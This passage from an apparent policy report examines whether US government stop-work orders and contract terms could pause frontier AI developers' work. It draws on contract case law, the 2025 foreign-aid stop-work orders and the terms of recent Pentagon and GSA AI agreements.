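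A contractor that finishes on time normally gets no overhead. In *Interstate*, a protest held up the renovation of army barracks for more than four months, but the company still finished within the original contract period. To recover overhead, it had to prove that it had planned from the outset to finish early, was able to, and would have done so without the delay. A manager testified that the company would have finished six months sooner, but that wasn't enough because no document from the time supported the claim.

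Many AI contracts would not meet this requirement. AGR had agreed to provide IT support for a set period, so it had no project to finish early, and the Army didn't extend the period after the stoppage. The same would apply to a one-year supply of chatbot subscriptions. If the government stopped the service for three months and let the contract end on its original date, the developer would recover nothing under the formula.

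### The standby test

To recover overhead, the contractor must also show that the government kept it on standby, ready to restart at any moment. *P.J. Dick Incorporated v. Principi* (2003), a case about a hospital extension in Michigan, sets out the fullest version of the test. If a written order suspends all work for an uncertain time and requires the contractor to stay ready to resume immediately or on short notice, the contractor needs no further proof of standby. Otherwise, the contractor must show that the delay was substantial and indefinite, that it had to be ready to resume at full speed immediately, and that most or all of the work had stopped.

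A company can be on standby even if its employees are working on other jobs. In *Interstate*, the company had let two labourers go and moved everyone else to other jobs, so the ASBCA concluded that it couldn't have been on standby. Michel called this the wrong test, because standby depends on whether work on the contract has stopped. If employees had to sit idle, a company that kept its direct costs down, as it should, couldn't recover its overhead.

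A contractor usually isn't on standby if only part of its work has stopped. P.J. Dick kept working on other parts of the hospital during the delays. Even in the worst period, its billings were 47 percent of what they had been a month earlier, and the court agreed that it hadn't been on standby. In *Melka Marine, Inc. v. United States* (Michel 1999), a dredging company was waiting for a permit but had repairs to do under the same contract, and it couldn't claim standby while it was doing them.

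The government can also avoid standby by naming a restart date or by giving the contractor time to gather its workers again. Once the Navy told Melka that dredging wouldn't begin until October, for example, the company was free to take its equipment elsewhere. Michel noted that the government controls whether a contractor is on standby and can use either method to avoid paying unabsorbed overhead.

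A 90-day stop-work order is hard to classify as a definite or indefinite delay. The contractor knows the latest date the order can end, unless it agrees to an extension. In AGR's case, D'Alessandris decided that a protest with a limit of 100 days wasn't an indefinite delay, and a 90-day order looks even more definite. But the agency could cancel the order at any time and expect work to resume, and in *Interstate*, Michel described a delay caused by a protest as uncertain. *Interstate* is binding precedent, unlike the AGR decision, but the court didn't examine the time limit on protests. An agency that wanted to limit what it owes could state in the order that work will restart on day 91.

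If the contractor proves standby, the government can respond with evidence that the contractor could have found other work to cover its overhead. The contractor then has to persuade the judge that finding such work was impractical. Michel explained in *All State* that the contractor doesn't have to show it was impossible.

To count against a company's claim, the other work must also replace the suspended contract. The new jobs that a healthy company takes on in its ordinary business don't count. Melka had brought forward two smaller jobs while it waited, and a lower court held that any other work defeated the claim. Michel sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether those jobs were replacements and, if so, whether they had covered the overhead that the government's contract would have paid for.

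The Navy lost on this point in a later case involving Alderman Building. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ASBCA Provides Guidance on Establishing Contractor Standby and Replacement Work Sufficiency* (2020) explains that the Navy showed that Alderman took on some replacement work, but not that it took on enough. The Navy had also made it harder for Alderman to accept other work by giving very short notice of each restart. Alderman recovered all the overhead it claimed, but its separate claim for standby labour failed.

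### Why an AI developer might recover little

The case law suits contractors such as a dredging company whose barge is stuck at one site. An AI developer can often move its engineers to another project the next morning, and it can switch its chips to another customer's work within hours. If the government gave the developer two weeks to bring everyone back, the developer would struggle to argue that it had been on standby.

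Replacement work would also be a problem. Melka could take on only one large dredging project at a time, so the government argued that Melka's other jobs must have replaced the suspended one. A developer short of chips is in much the same position. If it has more customers than it can serve, it can use the capacity freed by a halt for work it would otherwise have turned away.

The developer's case would be stronger if it used the chips to train its own next model, because no customer would be paying for that work during the halt. But the government could reply that the company chose an investment over a paying customer. None of these decisions deals with that situation.

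The table again uses the $40 million contract. The overhead figure comes from the calculation above, and I invented the rest: 60 employees at $1,000 a day each, reserved computing at $30,000 a day, the restart costs, and a 10 percent profit rate. In the first column, the government requires the developer to keep its staff and chips ready for all 90 days. In the second, the developer moves them to other work after ten days.

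| Item | Staff and chips held ready | Staff and chips moved after ten days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Idle staff | $5.40 million | $0.60 million |
| Reserved computing | $2.70 million | $0.30 million |
| Restart | $0.30 million | $0.60 million |
| Unabsorbed overhead | $2.96 million | $0 |
| Profit at 10 percent | $1.14 million | $0.15 million |
| **Total** | **$12.50 million** | **$1.65 million** |

The developer in the second column isn't necessarily worse off, since its staff and chips did useful work for 80 days. A company also can't choose the first column just to collect more. Unless the order required it to hold everything ready, the government would refuse to pay for idle time the company could have avoided.

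The duty to keep costs down is a serious problem for a paid pause because it pushes the developer to put its researchers and chips back to work as quickly as possible, and that work may well include training another model. Under the existing clause, the developer would be paid most if its staff and chips stood idle, but an ordinary order gives it a strong reason to keep them busy. Halting a whole training run is a separate matter and would cost much more.

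The two sides can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a daily rate. P.J. Dick failed the standby test but still recovered its overhead, because during the litigation it had signed an agreement with the government that set daily rates for field and head-office overhead. The Federal Circuit held that the Department of Veterans Affairs' board of contract appeals had misread the agreement by also requiring the company to prove standby.

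### When the order ends in termination

A contractor can still claim the reasonable costs of a stop-work order if the agency terminates the stopped work. The clause mentions only costs in that situation, but the ASBCA held that Wolverine Tube was also entitled to a fair profit on any costs found allowable and to the reasonable cost of preparing its settlement. According to King & Spalding, a contractor can't collect a profit in a settlement if it would have lost money by finishing the contract.

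Wolverine's case also shows the risk a contractor takes when it resumes work after a stop-work order lapses. The Air Force let its order lapse after 90 days, so the company went back to work, bought tooling and placed a large order for materials. More than a year later, the Air Force terminated the contract and paid only a small fraction of the company's claim. The ASBCA agreed that the order had expired but wouldn't award most of the costs without further proceedings, because the Air Force disputed whether they were reasonable and belonged to the contract. Under the contract, Wolverine bought production materials at its own risk until the Air Force approved the first pallets.

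A developer that bought a year of computing capacity on day 91, while officials were still reconsidering the project, could face similar questions. Inside Government Contracts recommends checking with the contracting officer in writing before spending heavily.

Overhead is harder to recover if the agency terminates the contract before work has properly begun. According to Newman's partial concurrence in *Nicon, Inc. v. United States*, the Federal Circuit majority held that the Eichleay formula didn't apply to such a contract, though the company could still try to prove its unabsorbed overhead another way. Newman would have allowed the formula, reasoning that nobody knows during a standby period whether the contract will go ahead.

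Under a rule the FAR Council proposed in June 2026, a terminated contractor would also have to submit its settlement proposal within 90 days. If the contractor misses that deadline, the contracting officer decides the amount alone and the contractor loses its right to appeal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). Lists of leftover inventory would be due in 60 days instead of 120. Audits of large proposals would become optional, which might speed up some payments. The public comment period closed on July 23, 2026.

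The new deadlines would take effect through revised termination clauses, so a company whose contract has the older wording would presumably keep the full year. Under the new wording, a developer would depend on its subcontractors to send their figures in time.

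## The foreign-aid stop-work orders of 2025

In early 2025, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used stop-work orders to halt thousands of aid projects within weeks. This episode provides the best recent evidence from stop-work orders on three assumptions behind a paid pause: that orders take effect quickly, that compensation covers contractors' losses, and that stopped work can restart. The orders did take effect quickly, but the episode cast serious doubt on the other two assumptions.

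The circumstances were unusually hostile. Senior officials wanted to close USAID, and the agency was losing the staff it needed to pay its contractors. A government that wanted a pause to go smoothly could manage it much better. But a company signing a contract today doesn't know who will be running the agency when an order arrives.

### How quickly the work stopped

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14169, which paused foreign development assistance and gave officials 90 days to review every program. Four days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a memorandum in which he suspended new funding and told contracting and grant officers to "immediately issue stop-work orders" on existing awards. Judge Amir Ali describes these events in *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State*, a March 2025 opinion of the federal district court in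 Washington, D.C. The officers sent waves of standard letters, some of which gave no reason except the executive order.

Within a few weeks, the State Department had suspended more than 7,000 awards and USAID thousands more. By mid-February, large USAID partners such as DAI, Chemonics and FHI 360 were furloughing staff, according to Devex's *Mass cancellation of USAID contracts raises legal questions*. By then, a coalition of current and former USAID workers had counted more than 11,300 lost jobs in the United States and nearly 52,000 worldwide. The coalition was not neutral, so its count is best treated as a rough guide.

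The "awards" included contracts under the FAR, which can contain the stop-work clause, as well as grants and cooperative agreements, which support an organisation's work under separate rules. Several grant recipients argued in a March 2026 lawsuit that those separate rules don't allow stop-work orders on policy grounds, as Bloomberg Law reported in *State Department Hit With Grant Breach Lawsuit in Claims Court* (2026). The totals the government gave Ali combine both kinds of agreement, so they can't show how many FAR contracts it stopped.

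Officials also froze payments when they issued the orders, which helped stop the work. A contractor that depends on USAID for most of its income will soon have to stop if USAID doesn't pay. A frontier AI developer with plenty of private customers wouldn't face that pressure, so a stop-work order would have to be effective without it.

By February 26, 33 days after Rubio's memorandum, the agencies had reviewed their awards and terminated about three-quarters of them, without using the full 90 days.

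| Agency | Awards terminated | Awards kept | Share terminated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| USAID | About 5,800 | About 500 | 92% |
| State Department | About 4,100 | About 2,700 | 60% |
| Both | About 9,900 | About 3,200 | 76% |

On March 10, 2025, Rubio announced that he was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programs, according to Global Health Council's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a filing by aid groups suing the government. By dollar value, however, the agency had terminated just under half of its awards by March 2025 (over $76.5 billion of $159 billion), according to *Terminated USAID Awards in Haiti*, an audit by its inspector general, USAID OIG. The programs that survived must have been much larger on average than those cancelled.

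Commercial contractors still lost heavily. *Who lost the most* (Alcega, 2025) identified 20 major US contractors that had each lost more than $100 million in planned funding.

The two sides disagree about whether the review was genuine. USAID's deputy administrator, Pete Marocco, told the court that policy staff, a senior official, Marocco himself and finally Rubio had considered each award, starting from a spreadsheet with one line per agreement. The plaintiffs called this a sham and produced statements from contracting officers who thought nobody could have examined so many awards individually. Another officer's account, *General Malfeasance by USAID and its Office of Acquisition and Assistance*, describes an instruction to terminate about 800 awards, given on February 6, a week before the review Marocco described.

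If officials had already decided in January to end most of the programs, they should have sent termination notices instead of stop-work orders. Ali thought the evidence raised real questions about pretext, but he didn't find the strong showing of bad faith that the law requires. An agency can apparently use a stop-work order as the first step of a termination with little risk that a court will find it did so.

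### Waivers and restarts

Rubio exempted some work from the freeze, including emergency food aid, military financing for foreign governments, and legitimate expenses incurred before the pause. He could also grant waivers to particular programs. Pauses tend to need exceptions like these because some work is dangerous to interrupt.

The waivers worked poorly. State Department officials couldn't tell one organisation how to qualify, and USAID's bureaus didn't answer its questions. An organisation with a waiver might still receive no money, because the agencies had disabled their payment systems. One company received waivers for only 30 days and couldn't tell whether it would have to stop again after that. An internal USAID memo blamed shifting guidance and the agency's leaders, who had failed to release money even for approved activities. The government's lawyers admitted to "hiccups". House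 Oversight Democrats, who opposed the cuts, also reported that partners widely struggled to get waivers, and that food and care products rotted or expired before reaching anyone.

These failures are some of the best evidence on whether stopped work can restart, because the agencies terminated most of the other awards before anyone could try to restart them. Programs with waivers were allowed to resume, but some couldn't because they had no funds. A duty to resume work when an order ends is of little use if the contractor can't pay its staff.

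Some work resumed. The freeze had interrupted a clean-up of contaminated soil at Bien Hoa, an air base in Vietnam that US forces once used. "If you stop in the middle, it's worse than if you never started," someone told the journalist Barry-Jester. The State Department later said that the Bien Hoa contracts were "active and running", but it didn't answer her detailed questions.

Other projects lost time or people they couldn't easily replace. The freeze delayed time-sensitive malaria campaigns in five African countries and disrupted clinical trials of HIV prevention drugs. A refugee organisation laid off 535 people. Another plaintiff expected to shrink from more than 250 employees to as few as ten if USAID didn't pay what it owed. Even if the agency had reversed the freeze a month later, these organisations would have had to hire again before they could do much. On July 1, 2025, USAID stopped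 running foreign aid, and the State Department took over what remained.

### What contractors were paid

The government may owe a stopped contractor both payment for work completed before the order and an adjustment for the costs of the stoppage. In 2025 it fell badly behind on paying for completed work, which should have been the easier of the two.

DAI said USAID had failed to pay over $120 million in invoices for completed work, some of them already overdue. Chemonics said it was owed about $103.6 million for work it did in 2024 and had sent most of the invoices for that work before the stop-work orders. The Bulwark's *Trump Gutting of USAID Moves on to Killing Its Contracts* took both figures from the companies' lawsuit. These were ordinary bills, so neither company should have needed an equitable adjustment to collect them.

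On February 13, Ali temporarily barred the government from enforcing the blanket freeze. Twelve days later he asked its lawyer what the agencies had done to release the money, and the lawyer couldn't say. Ali gave the agencies 36 hours to pay for work finished before February 13. The government asked the Supreme Court to cancel that order. On March 5 the Court declined, but told Ali to consider how quickly the agencies could realistically pay.

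USAID then had about 2,000 payments outstanding. The two agencies could previously process several thousand payments a day, but the government reported that it had processed about 100 overnight. Ali set a rate of 300 payments a day.

The government argued that contractors had suffered no irreparable harm, since they could recover their losses later. A paid pause relies on the same reasoning. Ali rejected the government's argument because some of the organisations might not survive long enough to recover their losses. One small energy and infrastructure business said it would have to close without immediate payment. Marocco had even cited the plaintiffs' possible insolvency as a reason not to pay them, arguing that they would spend the money immediately and the government couldn't recover it if it won the case.

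A large AI developer could survive a few months of late payment, but some of its subcontractors, or a small AI company that relies on one government customer, might not.

More than a year later, many partners were still waiting to be paid. According to Devex's *Costs of Closing Down USAID* (2026), USAID told Congress in spring 2026 that it had $19.2 billion to close out terminated awards. The money was to cover unpaid invoices, termination costs, overhead adjustments, equipment disposal and other claims. The figure is an upper limit for the whole close-out and doesn't show how much contractors had received for stopping work.

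Seventeen Democratic senators told Rubio that spending this money on closeout amounted to illegally withholding funds that Congress had provided for aid (Miolene, 2026, *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of 19.2 Billion USAID Funds*). The contractors had no part in that dispute, but they had reason to care about the outcome.

USAID hired 2TechJV to help with the closeout for nearly $81 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *USAID Closeout Task Order Worth $81 Million Withstands Protest* (2026). Some contractors were suing over much smaller sums. In March 2026 a Maryland business told the Court of Federal Claims that the government owed it more than $610,000 for work on projects in Zambia and Jordan, Lotshaw (2026) reported in *USAID Contractor Sues Feds Over $610K In Unpaid Invoices*.

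As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a total for the equitable adjustments that contractors received because of the stop-work orders. The adjustments may be included in termination settlements, since most of the stopped awards were terminated. Congress has asked the Government Accountability Office to assess what the pause and the terminations cost or saved, and in March 2026 the office was still gathering evidence from former USAID officials (GAO 2026).

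Reviews of other cuts from the same period suggest the savings will be smaller than officials claimed. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) concluded that the savings reported from terminations at the Department of Homeland Security wouldn't fully materialise. Newhouse (2026) writes in *State Department's push to cancel hundreds of contracts left behind a trail* that several oversight reports have also found that agencies made costly operational errors in carrying out the cuts.

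Contractors whose claims are heard may still recover only part of their losses. The Government Contractor's *Olé Olé Olé Olé* (2026) describes a case outside the aid program. Capital FM, a Zambian radio broadcaster, had a commercial contract with the US Agency for Global Media. When the agency terminated the contract, Capital FM claimed severance costs and the cost of several months of prepaid airtime. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals allowed the severance but denied the cost of airtime beyond the contract's 30-day notice period, even though Capital FM said it couldn't resell the slots. An AI developer that had reserved a year of computing capacity for a government customer could face a similar problem.

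Contractors that need cash can also give up too much to get it. *And The OsCDAr Goes To . . . The CDAcademy Awards* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes a case in which the government offered Medical Receivables Solutions less than a quarter of what it had requested after a termination. The company wanted the money quickly and signed an amendment waiving any further charges arising from the termination. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held it to the waiver.

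### Whether a court can lift the order

A contractor that thinks a stop-work order is unlawful may want a judge to cancel it immediately. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets federal district courts set aside many agency decisions that are arbitrary or illegal. But the APA doesn't cover claims for money damages or disputes that another law sends elsewhere.

Two laws send contract disputes elsewhere: the Contract Disputes Act, which governs claims under FAR contracts, and the Tucker Act, which sends other contract claims above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money and generally can't order an agency to let a contractor return to work. The boards of contract appeals can't revive a contract either. Arnold & Porter reports that when Texas Industrial Security asked the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals to suspend the cancellation of its contract, the board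 said it had no power to do so.

In the aid cases, the government argued that the plaintiffs had relabelled a contract dispute over late payments to stay in district court. The plaintiffs replied that they were challenging Rubio's blanket policy, which would be unlawful whether or not it breached anyone's contract. Ali agreed with the plaintiffs, reasoning that if a judge cancels an unlawful policy and the government then has to release money it was withholding, the payment isn't damages.

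On March 10, 2025, Judge Ali barred the agencies from giving effect to the stop-work orders, suspensions and terminations they had issued between January 20 and February 13. A district court can therefore lift stop-work orders, at least when they all come from one policy. But Ali left the later mass terminations in place and refused to make the government keep working with the plaintiffs. For many plaintiffs, the ruling against the stop-work orders came after the agency had already ended their projects.

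Another judge on the same court reached the opposite result the next day. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops had asked the court to stop the government from pausing or cancelling agreements that funded its work with refugees. In *United States Conference of Catholic Bishops v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), Judge Trevor McFadden held that the bishops were seeking a purely contractual remedy, which he had no power to give.

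The Supreme Court has since moved closer to McFadden's view. In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, it paused an order that required the Education Department to keep paying terminated grants, because the dispute probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The government then asked Ali to commit to lifting the part of his order on payment for past work. He declined in May, saying the ruling didn't change his analysis, according to Law360's *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State* (2025).

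In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided in August 2025, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court thought that researchers probably had to challenge the termination of their grants in the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority left in place, for the time being, a district court's decision against the policy behind those terminations.

Both were emergency rulings about grants, so they don't settle what happens to a FAR contractor. If anything, a FAR contractor has a weaker case. Ali noted that some of the aid groups had cooperative agreements or subawards, which might not fall under either contract law, and that those groups would then have nowhere else to bring their claims. A company with an ordinary FAR contract can't make that argument, because it can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act.

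The aid litigation also became a dispute over whether the President can refuse to spend money that Congress has provided. Ali had ordered the government to make all the 2024 aid money available. An appeals court overturned that part of his order in August 2025, holding that the plaintiffs couldn't bring their constitutional claim. Ali then issued a new order on different grounds. On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended the new order as it applied to about $4 billion that Trump had asked Congress to cancel, reasoning that the law on withholding funds probably prevented private groups from suing under the APA. The Court called this a preliminary view, and it didn't decide whether a contractor can have a stop-work order lifted.

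Dreid (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* that a judge dismissed three claims in a foreign-aid suit in September 2026 and let 15 proceed. The suit appears to be the Global Health Council case, which had 18 claims.

Claims for money have made some progress. Some people who worked for USAID under individual service contracts are suing in the Court of Federal Claims. They allege that the agency ended more than a thousand such contracts in bad faith, and they want termination costs and lost pay for the rest of the contract period. The government says it lawfully terminated the contracts for convenience. In April 2026, Judge Tapp refused to dismiss the case in *Danziger et al v US* (2026). The ruling decided only that the allegations were plausible, so the workers still have to prove them. Crowell & Moring, which represents the workers, adds in *COFC Holds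 that USAID Contractors Properly Pleaded Breach of Contract* (2026) that the government's partial payment of termination costs didn't defeat the claim. According to the Danziger v. USA Class Action Website, others whose contracts USAID ended in the same way have until December 7, 2026, nearly two years after the freeze began, to join the class.

An AI developer that received a single stop-work order under a FAR contract would probably have to obey it and claim money later. If officials sent similar orders to every frontier developer under one announced policy, the companies could challenge the policy itself in district court, as the aid groups did, and would have a better chance of getting the orders lifted. Officials planning a coordinated pause would therefore need to explain their policy better than Rubio's memorandum explained the aid freeze. Ali objected mainly that nothing in the memorandum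 explained why reviewing the programs required stopping all of them at once.

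## Which AI agreements signed since 2024 let the government stop work

No agency or frontier AI developer appears to have published an agreement that gives the government a right to stop the developer's work. The full texts of most of these agreements aren't public, so some may still include such a right. The evidence comes from the legal form of each agreement, the templates officials start from, and the few terms the parties have announced.

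An agreement's legal form determines what the government can do when the agreement has no terms on stoppages. Under some forms the government can still end the deal, while under others it has only the rights it negotiated.

### Negotiated FAR contracts

An agency is most likely to have the right to stop work under a contract it negotiates under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) for research or custom work. FAR *42.1303 Stop-work orders* expressly allows stop-work orders in such contracts.

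Contracting officers use the stop-work clause for this kind of work. A model research contract from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, lists the clause with Alternate I, the version for cost-reimbursement contracts. The clause also appears in *Section F.3* of the contract under which a private operator runs Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory.

An agency that hired a developer to train a model under a contract like DARPA's could order the training to stop. None of the well-known agreements signed since 2024 seems to take this form. The government has mostly bought finished AI products or paid for prototypes built on them, using simpler agreements for both.

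FAR contracts also contain the protest clause, which the Army used to stop AGR's work. Its text, reproduced in a contract document from Colonna's Shipyard (2025), allows a halt only after a bid protest or when one is likely. An agency could use the clause to stop OpenAI's work if a rival challenged an award to OpenAI, but not if a model did something alarming in a test.

### Commercial contracts

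When an agency buys a product off the shelf, the main terms come from FAR clause 52.212-4. None of its 21 paragraphs lets the government pause the work, but one lets it terminate all or part of the contract for its own convenience. That paragraph, quoted in Public Contracting Institute's *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024), requires a terminated contractor to "immediately stop all work hereunder" and make its suppliers and subcontractors stop too.

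Terminating a contract costs the government little. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, it must pay the seller a percentage of the price that reflects the work done before the termination notice, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. If the Department of Veterans Affairs bought a year of chatbot subscriptions for $600,000 and ended the contract after three months, it would owe about $150,000 plus those charges.

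But a termination is a poor substitute for a pause, because the seller has no duty to stay ready or resume work. If the department wanted the chatbot again 90 days later, it would need a new contract, and the company could ask for a higher price or refuse to sell.

The department could add a right to pause work to the contract before signing it. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018), from a group that Congress created to simplify defence buying, notes that officers may tailor 14 of the 21 paragraphs, including the two on termination. The department could also add the optional stop-work clause.

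The department faces two obstacles to adding a stop-work right. First, the codified FAR generally requires tailored terms to fit customary commercial practice unless the contracting officer obtains a waiver. Software suppliers often reserve the right to suspend a customer's access, but it would be very unusual for a customer to have the right to order a supplier to stop developing its product. Second, once both sides have signed, FAR 52.212-4 allows changes only by written agreement, so the department couldn't add the right without the company's consent.

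### Other transaction agreements

The Defense Department signs its prototype agreements under section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code. Because these fall outside the FAR, the parties have to negotiate any right to stop or end the work.

The Department of Defense's *DoD OT Guide* (2023) advises officials to negotiate terms in each agreement that specify when either party may terminate, how much notice it must give, and how to calculate any payment. For most agreements, it also recommends giving the government the right to terminate if funding runs out.

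The guide's advice on changes comes closest to a paid pause. Officials who want to change the terms without the company's consent should consider specifying whether the company gets paid for the change, how it requests payment, and how the parties settle disagreements about the effect on price. A right to halt work for 90 days could be one such change. Without that right, officials could only ask the company to pause, or end the agreement if its terms allow.

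According to the guide, a company that loses an agreement doesn't necessarily deserve payment for work in progress, and officials should find out what risks companies in its industry normally accept. One agreement might reimburse all reasonable costs up to the termination date, while another might pay nothing for an unfinished milestone.

The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, so a company ordered to stop work couldn't use the claims process available to FAR contractors. It would rely on whatever dispute process its agreement provides.

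However, agencies may use FAR clauses in other transaction agreements, according to slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel (2019), a body for company lawyers. An officer could therefore have added the ordinary stop-work clause to any of the Pentagon's AI agreements.

A successful prototype can lead to a production award without another competition if the department awarded the prototype competitively. According to the guide, the production award can be either another agreement outside the FAR or a FAR contract. If the department chose a FAR contract to expand the use of a developer's model, it would have another chance to include a stop-work clause.

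### Cooperative research agreements

A federal laboratory can also work with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't legally give the company money. These agreements fall outside the FAR and commonly let either side leave after giving notice.

The laboratory and the company could agree that the laboratory may suspend the joint work, but the laboratory couldn't cover the company's idle costs under the same agreement. To be compensated, the company would need a separate contract with an agency that could pay it.

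### Sales through cloud firms and resellers

Developers often reach government users through another company. Anthropic has said that military and intelligence users use its Claude models on classified networks through the data firm Palantir, and that special government versions run on Amazon Web Services. In July 2025 the Pentagon also gave its commands access to AI models through an Army system powered by the company Ask Sage, according to GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*.

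The government's contract may be with a company that supplies the developer's model, such as Palantir or Ask Sage, rather than with the developer. A stop-work order would then apply to the developer only if the developer's agreement with that company allowed a halt, and the company might have to keep paying for model access it had promised to buy.

A developer working as a subcontractor would also find it harder to get paid, because subcontractors generally can't bring claims against the government in their own name. It would have to persuade the main contractor to pass the claim on, and the main contractor may not want a dispute with its customer.

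Private operators run most of the national laboratories for the Energy Department. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make Anthropic's models available to more than 10,000 staff. If Livermore's operator has a contract like Brookhaven's, the Energy Department can order the operator to stop work, but the order would reach Anthropic only through the operator's purchase of the models.

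Officials who want the right to stop a developer's work would do best to sign with the developer directly. Otherwise, they need to require the main contractor to put a matching stop-work term in its subcontract with the developer. The Pentagon's guide recommends considering which terms should pass down to subcontractors, but leaves the choice to the negotiators.

### What the Pentagon's templates contain

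The published template that gives the clearest picture is DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025), which pays a company a fixed sum for each milestone. None of its 19 articles has a heading about stopping or suspending work. It does have a termination article, which lets either party leave by written notice after consulting the other:

> "Subject to a reasonable determination that the program will not produce beneficial results"

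This wording suits failing research much better than it suits a model that works too well. DARPA could argue that a dangerous model isn't a "beneficial" result, but the company could reply that the model had passed every milestone in the agreement. Unlike the standard FAR clauses, the article also gives the company a way to leave the agreement, so a developer under pressure to pause might try to leave instead.

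DARPA couldn't impose a pause by amending the agreement, because the template lets it make only minor administrative changes, such as naming a new paying office, without the company's approval.

Suppose a developer signs this template for $10 million, with five milestones worth $2 million each. It has completed two and received $4 million when DARPA grows worried about the third. DARPA has several options, and none of them is a stop-work order:

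- It can ask the developer to sign an amendment that moves the remaining milestones back by 90 days and, if the developer insists, pays for the delay.
- It can consult the developer and terminate, if it can reasonably conclude that the program won't produce beneficial results. The two sides would then negotiate a settlement.
- It can let the current phase finish and decline to buy the next one, if the agreement includes an option for a second phase.

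If DARPA simply told the developer to stop and the developer obeyed, DARPA would pay nothing more until the developer completed the third milestone. The developer could claim for its losses, but the template excludes lost profits and limits damages to the amount DARPA had already paid when the dispute arose. That limit is $4 million in this example and would be zero before the first payment.

The dispute process can take almost ten weeks to produce a joint decision, which is slow for a 90-day halt. After giving notice of the dispute, the developer has five working days to request that decision from a senior DARPA official and one of its own executives. DARPA then has 30 days to set out its position, and the two decision-makers have another 30 to decide. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to DARPA's deputy director and possibly to the Court of Federal Claims.

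The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which made the best-known AI awards, sponsors an online marketplace called Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. The marketplace's *Acquisition Guide* (2025) for buyers lists 13 topics that other transaction agreements often cover. The list includes termination, disputes, changes to the agreement and limits on liability, but not stopping work.

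The guide expressly leaves the choice of clauses to the officer, so the list is only a suggestion. It also refers readers to DARPA's website for sample agreements. An officer who followed that advice when drafting an AI agreement could easily have started from a text with no stop-work article.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from companies that don't usually sell to the military, makes its prototype awards under the same law, as one of its solicitations shows. According to an early guide from DIUx, as the unit was then called, its teams send each company a basic template and then negotiate every term. They prefer commercial terms to FAR clauses because government terms can put companies off. A stop-work clause copied from the FAR would conflict with that preference, though nothing would prevent it.

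The DIUx guide suggests a gentler alternative to a stop-work order. If officials don't yet have the knowledge or money for a whole project, they can divide it into separately priced pieces and decide after each one whether to fund the next. A developer might agree to train a small model first and a larger one only if the department approved the test results. The department could then delay the larger model without ordering anyone to stop, but it would have no power to interrupt work it had already funded.

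### The Pentagon awards of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI an award with a $200 million ceiling. On July 14 the office announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out tasks instead of only producing text, for a range of military and office work.

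Anthropic's work under its two-year prototype agreement includes finding uses for frontier AI in the department, building prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data, and working with defence experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the agreement covers at least some training. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 makes it hard to know how much of the work continues.

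OpenAI's award is also a fixed-amount prototype agreement, according to the Defense Department's contract notice of June 16, 2025, with work due to finish in July 2026. The department committed just under $2 million at signing, about one percent of the ceiling. If OpenAI's agreement limited damages as DARPA's template does, the company could have recovered very little for an early halt.

The form of the Google and xAI awards is less certain because press reports call them only contracts. They are probably prototype agreements too, since the same office announced them together with Anthropic's and they have the same purpose and ceiling.

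None of the announcements mentions a right to stop work, but that isn't strong evidence against one, because announcements seldom describe such terms. The templates are better evidence, and they suggest that a termination right is likely and a stop-work right less so. But the Pentagon had four well-funded companies competing for its business, and a careful contracting officer could have asked for both rights.

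The department can also slow the work by buying less of it. Breaking Defense noted that the $800 million total depends on the CDAO exercising all its options, which it doesn't have to do. The government can control its spending this way, but it can't use unexercised options to halt work it has already ordered.

### The General Services Administration's deals

In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced several cheap AI deals. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its chatbot for $1 per agency for a year, Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents over 18 months. The companies hoped to win users who would later pay full price.

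GSA had already been adding AI products to its schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which any agency can order. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI had joined in July. These are commercial purchases, so the government can probably terminate them for convenience. It can pause them only if the schedule contract or an agency's order includes the optional stop-work clause.

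Under the ordinary termination formula, an agency that ended a $1 deal halfway through the year would owe the developer 50 cents, plus any reasonable charges the termination caused. The developer might have spent far more than that on computing for the agency's employees, but it chose to sell at a loss.

The one-year offers from OpenAI and Anthropic would have run out in August 2026 unless the parties extended or replaced them. A renewal would be a good time to add a pause right, since both sides have to sign again. But a developer selling its product for a dollar would have little reason to accept that right without something in return.

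GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026 shows how the government might add the same term to many contracts at once, but its reported subjects don't include a power to stop work. The revised version's ban on training on government data wouldn't let an agency decide when a developer's training runs start or stop.

If GSA proposed a clause that covered a developer's training schedule, it would be asking for much more than it did in the draft, and industry would presumably resist more strongly.

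### Testing agreements and classified work

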